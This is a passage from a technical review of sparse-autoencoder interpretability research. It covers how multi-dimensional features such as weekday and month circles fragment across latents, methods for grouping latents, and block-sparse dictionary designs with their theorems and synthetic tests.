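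An experiment on GPT-2 tested how well single latents can cover a temporal feature, which includes days, months and years. Each of 726 flat-autoencoder reconstructions of the feature's contribution was approximated with the best of $N$ temporal decoder directions. It took ten dimensions to explain 90% of the variance in these reconstructions. The largest error fell slowly as $N$ grew. At the covering bound's rate for ten dimensions and one active latent, ten times as many directions would reduce the error by only about 23%. Real autoencoders combine many latents, so this experiment measures the error from using one at a time.

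Latents that finely tile a manifold have decoder directions very close together, so close pairs provide another test for fragmentation. Michaud and colleagues found few such pairs in the Gemma Scope autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B. In some of these autoencoders, between 10 and 100 latents had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97. In the one they examined, those neighbours never fired in a sample of more than 250 million tokens, so the pairs were not tiling a manifold together. They found many more close pairs in Inception-v1, an image model, but these could be duplicates, which the L1 penalty does little to discourage.

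If latents are evenly spaced around a circle, neighbours reach a cosine of 0.97 only when there are at least 26 of them. With twelve, the cosine is only 0.87. The Gemma result is therefore evidence against very fine tiling of low-dimensional features, but not against coarse fragmentation like that of the months.

Dalili and Mahdavi instead grouped similar decoder directions into clusters and counted how many principal components explained 80% of the variance in each. The median cluster had 1.67 latents per component in Mistral 7B and 2.18 in GPT-2, which they see as a sign of redundancy. Ten orthogonal directions would already give a ratio of 1.25, so the excess is modest, especially in Mistral 7B.

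### What fragmentation costs

Even when a manifold is fragmented across many latents, their combined reconstruction follows the curves closely. Bhalla and colleagues also found the same structure in different autoencoders, which they compared using optimal transport, a method that finds the closest overall match between two sets of items. Decoder directions matched poorly across architectures, and activations on random text matched only slightly better, but activations on the points of a single manifold matched well.

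#### Stability

Bhalla and colleagues argue that training runs disagree because many tilings are equally good. This comparison is consistent with that view but does not test it, because it covers different architectures rather than repeated runs of one. Peng and colleagues found partial agreement between training sets, which measures the instability but does not identify its cause. A direct test would check whether latents that tile a known manifold are less stable than latents for one-dimensional features.

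#### Explanation

Dalili and Mahdavi measured feature absorption, in which a feature's main latents fail to activate on some of its occurrences and other latents represent them instead. For each of ten concept families, such as weekdays, countries and colours, they trained a linear probe to recognise the family in GPT-2 activations. In flat autoencoders with 24,576 latents and 120 active, all the main latents were inactive on 25% to 30% of the tokens that the probe identified correctly, while another latent carried much of the signal.

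A broader score, which also counts partial absorption, rose with the number of active latents. For BatchTopK it was 48.8% at 60 active latents, 55.2% at 120 and 65.9% at 240. Shattering should become less necessary when more latents can fire together, so this trend fits dilution better than shattering.

They also tested whether the latents that detect a family reveal which member is present. For the best flat autoencoder, a classifier using up to six latents identified the member 68.9% of the time. With up to 24 latents, accuracy rose to 86.7%, about the same as for a single block of width six, so the information is present but spread over more latents. The selection rule may exaggerate the difference, because it admits only latents that fire on at least half of the family's examples. A latent that responds only to Monday would be excluded, even though seven such latents, one for each day,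 would identify the weekday perfectly.

Bhalla and colleagues also argue that fragmentation makes automated explanation harder, but the available measurement suggests the opposite. In one standard test, a language model describes a latent from examples and then uses the description to predict where else the latent fires. Dalili and Mahdavi's block autoencoder scored 83.2%, while the flat autoencoders they compared it with scored 86.3% to 88.4%. A narrow detector is easy to describe accurately, and the test does not penalise a description for covering only one piece of a larger feature.

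Ma and colleagues show that such pieces can be misleading. They studied latents that fire more on reasoning text than on other text, in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. Depending on the combination, between 45% and 90% of these latents also fired when they inserted a few associated tokens into text without reasoning. They used a language model to construct counterexamples for the rest, and no latent met their criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. They did not establish that reasoning occupies a subspace, so their results are at most indirect evidence about fragmentation.

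#### Steering

Bhalla and colleagues expect single-latent steering to work poorly because it leaves the manifold, but they did not test this. Instead, they moved activations along the manifold by interpolating between the average activations of neighbouring values. For temperature, for example, the model's probabilities for words from "freezing" to "burning" changed smoothly. Dalili and Mahdavi steered with blocks and compared the results with steering by other blocks and random directions, but not by single latents. In a small study, Ma and colleagues steered with latents associated with reasoning, which had little effect on benchmark results. None of these experiments steered the same feature both with a single latent and along its manifold, so the claim that fragmentation makes steering worse is still an inference from geometry.

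#### Capacity and training data

The number of rarer features that an autoencoder loses to tiling is known only from simulations. Dalili and Mahdavi propose a further cost in training data, which is expensive because collecting activations from Mistral 7B takes about 25 times as long as training their autoencoder on them. If only one latent is active at a time, each of the $N$ latents that cover a feature must receive at least one activation. With probability $1-\delta$, this takes at least

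$$(N-1)\log\frac{N(1-\delta)}{\delta}$$

activations of the feature. They compare this with a sufficient number for estimating the whole subspace to within an error $\varepsilon$,

$$128\, d_i^2 \log\!\Bigl(\frac{2d}{\delta}\Bigr)\frac{t^2}{\varepsilon^2} ,$$

where $d_i$ is the subspace dimension and $t$ the length of the activations. The first number grows exponentially with $d_i$ because $N$ does, while the second grows only as $d_i^2$.

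For a circle, by contrast, the bound is lower for fragmentation than for the subspace. At an error of $t/10$ and 95% confidence, 16 latents with free signs need at least 86 activations, while the formula for the subspace gives about 529,000 in 768 dimensions. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because 86 is the minimum for seeing each latent fire once, which is far from enough to train it, and 529,000 is a generous guarantee. The theorems therefore show that fragmentation comes to need many activations in high dimensions and at high precision, but they do not estimate how many it needs for features like weekdays or months.

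## Inferring which latents or directions belong together

A fragmented feature is split across several dictionary atoms, so recovering it means inferring which atoms belong together. Signal processing researchers worked on this problem before anyone trained sparse autoencoders on language models. *Dictionary Optimization for Block-Sparse Representations* (Rosenblum, Zelnik-Manor and Eldar, 2010) gives a method for learning the atoms and their grouping together from data.

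### Learning atoms and blocks in turn

Rosenblum and colleagues minimise the reconstruction error over a set of training signals, with user-supplied limits of $s$ active blocks per signal and $b$ atoms per block. Their algorithm starts from a dictionary learned by K-SVD, a standard method that updates one atom at a time, and puts each atom in its own block. It then alternates between two steps.

The grouping step codes each signal with at most $sb$ atoms and lists the signals that use each atom. Each atom starts as its own block. The step then merges the two blocks whose lists share the most signals, as long as the merged block has at most $b$ atoms, and repeats until no merge fits within this limit. A signal that used both blocks now uses only one, so each merge lowers the number of active blocks, summed over all signals, by the number of signals the two blocks shared.

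The update step recomputes the codes with block orthogonal matching pursuit. Then, for each block, it takes the signals that use the block, subtracts what the other blocks contribute, and replaces the block's atoms with an orthonormal basis of the subspace that best fits the remainder. Updating the atoms one at a time, as K-SVD does, can leave two atoms of a block pointing in the same direction.

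Rosenblum and colleagues tested the method on random dictionaries of 60 atoms in 30 dimensions, with 20 blocks of width three. Each of the 5,000 signals used two blocks. Without noise, the method recovered 93% of the blocks, while K-SVD failed to find the dictionary. Updating the atoms under a fixed, arbitrary grouping also failed. In this test, two atoms from the same block share about 500 signals and two from different blocks share about 26, so the shared-signal counts are easy to interpret.

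Blocks are harder to recover when more of them are active. Given the true dictionary, the grouping step found every block when up to five were active and failed when six were. Five is the largest number for which the block version of the spark condition can hold here, since $2 \times 5 \times 3 = 30$. The full algorithm lost its advantage over K-SVD at four active blocks. When the noise had at least a tenth of the signal's power, K-SVD reconstructed the signals better than the true dictionary with the true blocks did.

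The method has no guarantee because the problem is non-convex, and Rosenblum and colleagues name local minima as a weakness. The result also depends heavily on the maximum block width. Merging continues until it reaches that limit, even for blocks that share no signals, so a one-dimensional feature gets grouped with other directions. In a test where half the blocks had width two and half had width three, recovery was clearly worse than with equal widths.

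Raw counts would also cause problems in language models, where some features are far more common than others. Two unrelated atoms that are each active on 10% of tokens are both active on 1% of tokens by chance. The two coordinates of a feature that occurs on 0.1% of tokens can both be active on at most 0.1%. The algorithm would merge the unrelated pair first, and a later round would have to undo the merge.

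### Clustering latents by direction

A trained autoencoder already provides the atoms, so only their grouping remains to be inferred. Engels and colleagues group latents whose decoder directions have high cosine similarity. This method relies on the tendency of sparse autoencoders to spread many latents over a plane, which makes neighbouring latents point in similar directions.

For each cluster, they keep only the tokens on which at least one of its latents fires, rebuild those activations from the cluster's latents alone, and plot the principal components. On synthetic data with two circles in orthogonal planes, with only one present at a time, the clusters matched the planes exactly. In GPT-2, they divided about 25,000 latents into 1,000 clusters and inspected roughly 500 by hand. In Mistral 7B, they linked each of 65,536 latents to its two nearest neighbours and removed links with a cosine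 below 0.5. This left about 2,700 clusters, and they inspected about 2,000. They found the weekday and month circles in both models and the years in GPT-2, but no other feature in Mistral 7B that was obviously interpretable and irreducible.

Grouping latents by decoder similarity can miss a feature that the autoencoder has captured well. Two latents along the axes of the weekday plane have a cosine of zero, so no positive threshold would link them. Neighbouring latents spaced evenly around a circle have a cosine above 0.5 only if there are at least seven latents. Tiling can also hide a group. In Llama 3.1 8B, years activate some latents for the last digit and others for the decade, and the two kinds need not point in similar directions.

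A threshold can also split a subspace. Suppose three latents lie in one plane at 0, 30 and 105 degrees. The first two have a cosine of 0.87 and form a cluster. The third lies in the plane they span, but its cosine with each of them is only 0.26 in absolute value, so it stays outside the cluster.

### Clustering latents by when they fire

The alternative is to look at which latents fire on the same tokens. Bhalla and colleagues note two difficulties with simple counts. Latents that fire almost everywhere overlap with everything, and concepts that tend to appear in the same texts overlap without sharing a subspace. They therefore fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe interacting magnetic spins. Each latent has a state $s_i = +1$ if it is active and $s_i = -1$ if it is not, and the probability of a joint state is

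$$p(s) \propto \exp\Bigl(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Bigr) .$$

The field $h_i$ accounts for how often latent $i$ fires on its own. To see what the coupling $J_{ij}$ measures, fix all the other latents and compare the two possible states of latent $i$:

$$\log \frac{P(s_i = +1 \mid \text{rest})}{P(s_i = -1 \mid \text{rest})} = 2h_i + 2\sum_{j \neq i} J_{ij}\, s_j .$$

Switching latent $j$ on raises these log odds by $4J_{ij}$, with all other latents held constant. If two latents fire together only because both accompany a latent for French text, their coupling is zero once the model includes that latent. Computing $p(s)$ requires summing over every possible joint state, so Bhalla and colleagues maximise the product of the conditional probabilities instead.

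For two latents alone, the coupling is a quarter of the log odds ratio,

$$J = \tfrac14 \log \frac{p_{11}\, p_{00}}{p_{10}\, p_{01}} ,$$

where $p_{11}$ is the share of tokens on which both fire, $p_{10}$ the share on which only the first does, and so on. If the two latents capture a plane, they fire together whenever the feature is present. With both active on 0.9% of tokens and each alone on 0.1%, $J$ is about $+2.3$. If they shatter a circle, each fires on its own arc. With each active on 1% of tokens and both on one token in a million, $J$ is about $-1.2$. Diluted features give a mixture of signs. Bhalla and colleagues therefore look for communities of latents with strong couplings of either sign.

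Negative couplings are harder to interpret than positive ones. Two latents that each fire on one token in 10,000 would coincide by chance on only about three of 300 million tokens, so finding no overlap is weak evidence that they exclude each other. Unrelated features can also exclude each other. Latents for French text and Python code would rarely fire together, so they would have a strong negative coupling, just as latents for Monday and Tuesday do.

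On the synthetic benchmark with 48 known manifolds, the couplings separated the manifolds best at intermediate numbers of active latents. Decoding through the recovered groups reproduced the shapes of all eight types of manifold. However, the benchmark combines manifolds at random, so it lacks the co-occurrence between concepts that makes real text difficult.

For Llama 3.1 8B, Bhalla and colleagues compared the Ising couplings with four simpler measures: decoder cosine similarity, conditional co-activation (the probability that one latent fires given that another does), correlation of activation strengths, and pointwise mutual information. They took the three most relevant latents for each of three concepts (weekdays, colours and temperatures) and checked whether each measure was high within a concept and low between concepts. The couplings and conditional co-activation gave the clearest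 separation. Decoder similarity and correlation of activation strengths failed.

This test is small, with nine latents that the researchers had selected using labels. The Ising model did no better than conditional co-activation, which takes much less computation. An Ising model of a dictionary with 32,768 latents has about 537 million couplings. The success of conditional co-activation also suggests that these latents overlap, because a shattered concept would score near zero on that measure.

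They then ran the search without labels on an autoencoder of that size. It found separate communities for temperature, colours and political bias, and one they had not known about, which encodes the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. They still describe such searches as unreliable, because latents that respond to several concepts blur the couplings, and recommend using them only until better methods exist.

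### When a plane is one feature

Either kind of clustering can return a plane that holds two separate features. Engels and colleagues address this with their notion of reducibility. In formal terms, some rotation and shift splits a reducible feature's coordinates into parts $a$ and $b$ whose distribution on the active inputs has one of two forms:

$$p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b) \qquad \text{or} \qquad p(a,b) = w\, q(a)\,\delta(b) + (1-w)\, r(a,b) .$$

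In the separable form on the left, the parts are independent. In the mixture on the right, a share $w$ of the inputs has $b = 0$ and so lies in a lower-dimensional space, and the rest lies outside it. Taken literally, the mixture form covers every feature that takes finitely many positions in a plane, because a line passes through any two of them. For example, if the seven weekdays are equally frequent, a line through two of them contains 2/7 of the inputs, so they are a mixture with $w = 2/7$.

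Engels and colleagues replace the strict conditions with two scores. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between $a$ and $b$ over all rotations, and a value near zero means that the feature is separable. The mixture index is

$$M_\epsilon(f) = \max_{v,\,c}\; P\Bigl( |v \cdot f + c| < \epsilon \sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(v \cdot f + c)^2]} \Bigr) ,$$

which is the largest share of points that fits into a thin band around a line. A high value suggests that part of the feature is one-dimensional. They use $\epsilon = 0.1$. For two-dimensional data, they try 1,000 rotation angles for the first score and find the best band for the second by gradient descent.

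The table applies these ideas to four idealised features. The last column lists what a method based only on sparsity would recover.

| Position when active | Mixture index | Independent after a rotation | Sparsity alone returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on a circle | 0.22 | no | a plane |
| Seven equally spaced weekdays | 0.29 | no | seven lines |
| Two independent coefficients, each uniform between −1 and 1 | 0.11 | yes | a plane |
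| One of two orthogonal directions at a time | at least 0.5 | no | two lines |

Only the separability index distinguishes the circle from the pair of independent coefficients. Sparsity does not, because in both cases the two coordinates always switch on together, and the mixture index is low for both. The independent coefficients fill a square and have zero mutual information when measured along its sides. On a circle, knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other, whichever axes one chooses.

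A test of independence has to use only the active tokens. Over all tokens, the two coefficients are strongly dependent, because one is nonzero exactly when the other is, so independent subspace analysis would put them in one group. On the active tokens, fourth-order statistics distinguish the square from the circle. The square has an excess kurtosis of $-1.2$ along its sides and $-0.6$ along its diagonals, while the circle has $-1.5$ in every direction.

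The test needs a candidate group to select the active tokens, so it can only be run after clustering, and clustering errors carry over into it. Engels and colleagues also apply it to reconstructions from the cluster's latents. If only one of those latents fires at a time, the reconstructions lie on a few rays even if the original activations filled the plane, and this raises the mixture index.

Engels and colleagues scored all 1,000 GPT-2 clusters on planes formed by successive principal components. When they ranked the clusters by the product of the separability index and one minus the mixture index, the weekdays came 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. A second way of combining the scores put the months 105th. The scores can therefore shorten a search, but they are not enough to determine whether a given cluster is one feature. Engels and colleagues don't know whether the other high-scoring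 clusters are features that they failed to interpret.

### The dispute over circles

A circle that passes both tests can still have another explanation. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) argue that circles like those of the months can arise when a network compresses many correlated one-dimensional features. In their account, "January" and "February" are separate features that each record whether a word is present, and the circle reflects how often the words occur together.

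January occurs with February and December more often than with August. Suppose the covariance of two months depends only on how far apart they are in the year and falls with that distance. Apart from the overall level, the strongest patterns of variation are then the waves $\cos(2\pi j/12)$ and $\sin(2\pi j/12)$ over the months $j = 1, \dots, 12$. A network that keeps only these two patterns places month $j$ at an angle of $30j$ degrees on a circle.

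Keeping only these patterns can be efficient because of how overlapping directions are read. If feature $i$ has value $f_i$ and direction $w_i$, a linear readout along $w_i$ returns

$$\lVert w_i \rVert^2 f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i^\top w_j)\, f_j .$$

Prieto and colleagues show that if the features vary along no more patterns than the network has dimensions, the best linear code makes the other features' contributions sum to $(1 - \lVert w_i \rVert^2) f_i$, exactly the missing part of the signal. They call this constructive interference, whereas the usual theory of superposition treats the sum as noise. If the months varied only along the two waves, each direction would need a squared length of $1/6$, and the other months would supply the remaining $5/6$ of the signal. The total squared length would be 2 instead of 12, so weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favours this arrangement.

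To test the idea, Prieto and colleagues trained an autoencoder on lists recording which of 10,000 common words appear in each passage of WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The autoencoder had 1,000 hidden dimensions and a ReLU on its output. The directions it learned for the months formed an ordered circle, with "Christmas" and "summer" near the months when they usually occur. Elhage and colleagues' toy models do not explain this circle, because correlated features in them usually took orthogonal directions or merged into one. The circle also depends on compression, since the month directions became nearly orthogonal as the number of dimensions grew. The Roman numerals kept their ordered structure up to a larger number of dimensions.

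If networks place correlated features close together, a cluster of similar decoder directions may represent a family of related words rather than the coordinates of a single feature. Prieto and colleagues found clusters of verbs, names and sports terms in their autoencoder, especially under strong compression or weight decay.

The shape of the activations cannot show whether the months are values of one continuous variable or separate features. In both cases, a single month would give one of twelve points on a circle. Engels and colleagues found in Mistral 7B that "winter" activates the region between December and January. This could be a position on a continuous circle of time, or the result of "winter" occurring in the same texts as those two months. They also found that phrases such as "very late on Monday" move the weekday representation towards Tuesday. That fits a continuous variable,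 but adding a weak Tuesday feature to a strong Monday feature would have a similar effect.

Prieto and colleagues accept that some circles represent a single variable. They distinguish presence-coding features, which record whether something is there, from value-coding features, which encode a number such as a coordinate or the sine of an angle. To produce value-coding features, they trained small networks to do modular addition and to give the relative position of two American cities. No pair of inputs appeared more than once, so correlations in the data could not explain the resulting circle and map. When they kept only the value-coding directions and replaced the rest, more than 90% of the dimensions, with their averages, accuracy was 94% for addition and 93% for the map. Removing only the value-coding directions reduced it to 3% and 22%.

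### What the interventions show

The evidence from language models that a circle acts as a unit comes from interventions by Engels and colleagues. They used prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday prompts and 125 of 144 month prompts correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10, about chance, although it has both the weekday and month circles. A model can therefore have a circle without being able to use it for this task, which is consistent with the circle arising from the statistics of text.

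In the two larger models, they located the plane of the circle at the starting day's token, moved the activation to the point for another day, and set everything outside the plane to its average over all prompts. They then measured how far the model's score for the original answer fell relative to its score for the answer that the new day implies. In early layers, this intervention had almost the same effect as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. It usually worked better than replacing the first five principal components.

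They also repeated the experiment in Mistral 7B with the plane they found by clustering latents. In layer 8, the average score difference was $-2.01$ for this plane and $-2.58$ for a plane fitted directly to the prompts. More negative values mean a stronger effect. When they applied both layer 8 planes in layer 6, the clustered plane gave $-2.32$ and the fitted plane gave 0.03. This is good evidence that unsupervised grouping found a subspace the model uses, at least for this task.

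The interventions show that two dimensions are enough for the model to identify the day. If the model needed seven separate presence features with information outside the plane, averaging away everything outside it should have broken the calculation. Shi and colleagues rank claims supported by interventions near the top of their scale of evidence about features, above claims based on reading a property from the activations.

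It is less clear whether the model treats the angle as a number. Engels and colleagues moved the activation to a grid of positions inside and outside the circle and found that Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle. But seven separate detectors, each responding to a direction in the same plane, would also divide it into sectors, because each corner of a heptagon lies furthest out in its own direction. Engels and colleagues also found another circle, ordered by the answer, in a later layer after removing what the starting day and the duration explain separately. This fits a calculation with angles but does not prove one. Mistral's performance on full turns, which should return the starting day or month, is mixed evidence. It got all seven prompts of the form "seven days from" wrong but answered 11 of the 12 prompts with twelve months correctly.

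The two accounts are compatible if correlations in text create the circle and later layers learn to calculate with it. They differ in how many dimensions a block for the months should have. A linear decoder applied to Prieto and colleagues' autoencoder explained 98% of the variance in each month's presence, which would be impossible if the month directions lay in a single plane. In a plane, the directions for January and July would sum to zero, as would those for April and October, so the two pairs would be indistinguishable. Text that involves two months could therefore test between the accounts in a language model. If the model distinguishes such pairs, it must use directions outside the plane, and a block of width two would be too narrow.

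## Dictionaries whose units are subspaces

A block-sparse autoencoder learns the atoms and their grouping in a single training run. The designer chooses the number of blocks $G$ and their width $b$ in advance and fixes which atoms belong to each block by number, so that with width six the first six atoms are block 1. Training then changes the atoms' directions, and so determines which directions share a block. The encoder keeps the $s$ blocks whose coordinate vectors $z_g = E_g x$ are longest, and the decoder adds up their contributions $D_g z_g$. The coordinates can be positive or negative, and they are not penalised individually within an active block.

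The limit on active blocks favours putting the directions of one feature in the same block. If 20 two-dimensional features are active, a full reconstruction needs 20 blocks when each feature has its own block, but 40 when each feature's two axes are in different blocks. The limit also favours merging separate features that usually occur together. Features that never occur together can share a block too, which saves atoms without using more active blocks. The limit therefore does not guarantee that a block holds a single irreducible feature.

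Selection depends only on the length of $z_g$, so the axes inside a block are arbitrary. Fel and colleagues therefore first use the length to measure how strongly the feature is present, then use the principal components of the block's contributions to locate the activation within the block.

### Four designs

Dalili and Mahdavi call their design SASA, for subspace-aware sparse autoencoder. It minimises

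$$\mathbb{E}\,\Bigl\lVert x - \sum_{g \in S} D_g E_g x \Bigr\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{g=1}^{G} \lVert D_g E_g \rVert_* ,$$

where $S$ contains the $s$ selected blocks and the nuclear norm $\lVert \cdot \rVert_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. The matrix $D_g E_g$ maps an activation to the block's contribution. Its nuclear norm equals the smallest possible value of $\tfrac12(\lVert D_g \rVert_F^2 + \lVert E_g \rVert_F^2)$ over all encoders and decoders with the same product, so the penalty works like weight decay. It shrinks directions that the block hardly uses, so that a block can have a lower rank than its width.

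Fel and colleagues built three other versions, which they call block-sparse featurizers.

| Design | Encoder | Active blocks | Constraint or penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SASA | learned separately | the $s$ longest | nuclear norm of each $D_g E_g$ |
| Vanilla | learned separately | the $s$ longest | limit on the size of each $D_g$ |
| Grassmannian | $\gamma D_g^\top$ | the $s$ longest | orthonormal atoms in each block |
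| Group lasso | learned separately | those above a learned threshold | sum of the lengths $\lVert z_g \rVert$ |

The Grassmannian version has no separate encoder, only one learned number $\gamma$ that rescales all the codes. The group lasso version shortens every block by its threshold, like the group lasso update, but in a single pass. All four designs also train unselected parts of the dictionary on the error that the active blocks leave. SASA trains coordinates that have been inactive for many training steps, and the other three train the next-longest blocks for the same activation.

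Fel and colleagues justify selecting whole blocks with a probabilistic model. Each block is active with probability $\pi$, and the coordinates of an active block are uniform in a ball of radius $R$. With a known dictionary and Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the most probable code minimises

$$\tfrac12 \lVert x - Dz \rVert^2 + \lambda \cdot (\text{number of active blocks}), \qquad \lambda = \sigma^2 \log\Bigl(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\,\mathrm{vol}(B_R)\Bigr) .$$

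This derivation explains why the penalty applies to blocks rather than to individual coordinates. It does not determine the size of $\lambda$, because it compares the probability that a block is off with the density of its coordinates when it is on, and a density depends on the unit of length. It also takes the dictionary as given, so it does not show that training will find the right blocks.

### The recovery theorem for SASA

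Dalili and Mahdavi prove that SASA's objective favours one block per feature in an idealised setting. Their theorem assumes that:

- Every activation contains the same single feature and no noise.
- The feature is uniformly distributed over the full sphere of radius $t$ in a subspace of dimension $d_i \geq 2$.
- Only one block is active at a time.
- The block width $b$ is at least $d_i$.
- The penalty satisfies $0 < \lambda < t^2/d_i$.

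Under these conditions, every global minimum of the objective assigns almost all activations to one block, and the range of that block's map $D_g E_g$ is exactly the feature's subspace.

We can see why by calculating the cost of a split. Let $m_1, m_2, \dots$ be the variances, along perpendicular axes, of the activations that a block receives, counted as zero whenever the block is off. If $m_j$ exceeds $\lambda/2$, the block represents that direction, and the reconstruction error and penalty together cost

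$$\lambda - \frac{\lambda^2}{4 m_j} .$$

Otherwise it drops the direction and the error is $m_j$. When $\lambda$ is small, each direction adds almost $\lambda$ to the loss in every block that represents it, even if the block captures only part of the feature.

For a circle of radius 1 and $\lambda = 0.1$, a single block has a loss of 0.19. If two blocks split the circle, each covering the points within 45 degrees of one axis, the total loss rises to 0.33 because each block still has to represent both directions of the plane.

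Without the penalty, both arrangements reconstruct the circle perfectly and have the same objective value. The theorem therefore depends on the nuclear norm. Nothing in the objectives of the vanilla and Grassmannian designs prevents two blocks from splitting one feature when the dictionary has spare blocks.

The penalty also makes the reconstruction too small, as the L1 penalty does. At the optimum, the block returns the activation multiplied by $1 - \lambda d_i/(2t^2)$, which approaches one half at the upper limit for $\lambda$. The factor is the same in every direction, so positions on the circle keep their angles. If features occurred one at a time and a feature were present on a share $p$ of activations, its variances and the limit on $\lambda$ would both be multiplied by $p$. A single value of $\lambda$ for the whole dictionary therefore affects rare and high-dimensional features most.

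The theorem covers only one active feature. When several are active, interference could lead the learned encoder to pick the wrong blocks, and Dalili and Mahdavi leave that case to future work. They also prove nothing about whether gradient descent reaches the global minimum, even with one active feature.

### Recovering known subspaces

Dalili and Mahdavi trained SASA on the same superposed synthetic data as the flat autoencoders whose latents they counted. The data had 256 features of 1 to 16 dimensions, with four active at a time. They used blocks of width 16, four active blocks and no nuclear-norm penalty. One block was enough to span the subspace of each feature with up to 12 dimensions, and 16-dimensional features needed 1.2 blocks on average. SASA explained between 95.6% and 98.9% of the variance in the feature subspaces. The subspace dimensions add up to more than twice the dimension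 of the space, so SASA recovered the subspaces from an overcomplete dictionary with unknown groups. However, Dalili and Mahdavi gave it a large enough block width and the correct number of active features.

Fel and colleagues ran a similar test on sums of single directions and curved manifolds, such as circles, spheres and tori. For each direction or manifold, they found the block whose firing best predicted its presence, then measured how much of the variance in its true contribution that block reconstructed ($R^2$).

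| Method | $R^2$ per block |
|---|---|
| Three block-sparse featurizers | 0.93 to 0.97 |
| TopK autoencoder | about 0.53 |
| SMixAE, as published | about 0.71 |
| SMixAE, repaired | about 0.85 |
| Mixture of factor analyzers, as published | 0.38 |
| Mixture of factor analyzers, repaired | about 0.88 |

The best possible score was 0.99. The TopK autoencoder scored low partly because the measure counts only one unit per manifold. One non-negative latent can explain at most a quarter of the variance of a circle centred on the origin, even if all the latents together reconstruct it perfectly, so the test does not show that TopK loses the manifolds. The block methods' success is more informative, because they learned without labels to put each manifold almost entirely into one block.

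### Why a mixture cannot represent a sum

SMixAE and the mixture of factor analyzers are two other recent designs with multi-dimensional units. Francel proposed SMixAE in 2026 for finding manifolds in language models. Its rectifier keeps codes non-negative, so each unit can represent only a cone within its subspace. Fel and colleagues allowed codes of either sign and replaced SMixAE's activation function with their own rule, which keeps the longest blocks. Together, these changes raised the score from 0.71 to 0.85.

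The mixture of factor analyzers, which Shafran and colleagues applied to language models in 2026, has a deeper problem because it assumes that every activation comes from exactly one of its Gaussian regions, each stretched along a few directions. It reconstructs an activation by averaging the regions' reconstructions, weighted by the probability that each region produced it, so the weights add up to one.

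Suppose that an activation is the sum $m_1 + m_2$ of contributions from two orthogonal subspaces, and that each region's own reconstruction recovers its part exactly. The mixture then returns

$$w\, m_1 + (1-w)\, m_2 ,$$

which cannot equal $m_1 + m_2$ for any $w$ between 0 and 1. With equal weights, both parts come back at half their length. With four active features, each would come back at a quarter of its length, which explains only 44% of its variance. The weights express doubt about which region produced the activation, whereas a sum requires several to be present at once. The mixture could give every combination of features its own region, but this leads back to the impractically large union of subspaces.

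The repair keeps the learned subspaces but adds their contributions instead of averaging them. This raises the score to 0.88, so the mixture had learned much of the right geometry, and its main fault was in how it combined the subspaces' contributions. Fel and colleagues call the repair a heuristic because the new decoding rule no longer matches the probabilistic model fitted during training.

Dalili and Mahdavi sorted 120,000 GPT-2 activations into 256 clusters and fitted a 16-dimensional subspace to each cluster. Projecting each new activation onto the span of up to 16 of these subspaces captured 84.0% of the variance, compared with 74.5% for the best fixed 256-dimensional subspace. Selecting subspaces for each activation helps, but this result doesn't show that the clusters correspond to features.

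### When the fixed width is wrong

A feature too large for one block needs several. When Dalili and Mahdavi reduced the block width from 16 to 8 in their synthetic test and kept four active blocks, features of 12 and 16 dimensions used about two blocks each. If the five feature dimensions in their results (1, 4, 8, 12 and 16) are equally common, four active features need 5.6 blocks on average, but only four can be active. The explained variance fell to 84.1% for 12-dimensional features and 83.0% for 16-dimensional ones. A TopK autoencoder with the same 32 active coordinates explained 94.3% at 12 dimensions and 47.1% at 16.

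Blocks also reconstruct small features less accurately than TopK when the budget is small. For one-dimensional features, blocks of width 8 explained 91.6% of the variance and TopK explained 99.6%. A block that represents a single direction still takes one of the four places and has seven coordinates that the feature doesn't need. These spare coordinates can reconstruct parts of other active features, which would make the block's length a less reliable measure of the feature.

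The nuclear norm penalty removes only some of the spare directions. In another synthetic test, 128 features had between one and eight dimensions, and SASA had 128 blocks of width 10. Without the penalty, the blocks that matched one-dimensional features needed 7.1 directions on average to account for 90% of the squared singular values. With the penalty, they needed 4.2, which is still about four times the true dimension. Blocks for eight-dimensional features stayed close to the right size, going from 8.1 to 7.9 directions. The penalty lowered the explained variance from 98.3% to 97.2%.

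### Choosing a width by description length

Reconstruction error cannot select the width, because wider blocks always reconstruct better. Fel and colleagues instead count how many bits it takes to transmit an activation with a fixed error $\delta$ per dimension. The total is

$$\log_2 \binom{G}{s} + \sum_g p_g \sum_{j=1}^{b} \tfrac12 \log_2\Bigl(1 + \frac{\sigma_{gj}^2}{\delta}\Bigr) + \sum_a \tfrac12 \log_2\Bigl(1 + \frac{r_a}{\delta}\Bigr) + \frac{G\,b(d-b)}{2N} \log_2 N .$$

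The first term is the code length for identifying the active blocks, and it is where blocks save most over single atoms. The second is the code length for their coordinates, where $p_g$ is the share of activations on which block $g$ fires and $\sigma_{gj}^2$ is the variance of its $j$th coordinate when it does. The third is the code length for the remaining error, which has variances $r_a$, and the last is the code length for the dictionary divided by the number of activations, $N$.

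An extra coordinate adds few bits if the block rarely fires. For example, a coordinate with variance $100\delta$ in a block that fires on 0.5% of activations adds about 0.017 bits per activation to the second term. If the block omits that coordinate and the error has no other variance in that direction, the third term grows by 0.29 bits, because the code for the error must cover that direction on every activation.

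They applied this to DINOv3, a vision model that represents an image as a set of patches with 768-dimensional activations. To choose $\delta$, they degraded the activations until the model's performance on other tasks fell. Classification and segmentation tolerated a loss of 20% of the variance, but depth estimation tolerated only 10%. They then trained 288 autoencoders with block widths of 1 to 32, 4,096 to 32,768 blocks, and 8 to 64 active blocks.

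At the 20% level, the Grassmannian version had the shortest descriptions with block widths between two and four, and the best width decreased as the dictionary grew. The best width for the vanilla version was between one and three, so in some settings blocks had little or no advantage over single directions. The group lasso version worked with the widest blocks but left a larger error. Fel and colleagues note that the minima are shallow and the grid of widths is coarse, and they trust the direction of the effect more than any particular width.

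### How many dimensions a block uses

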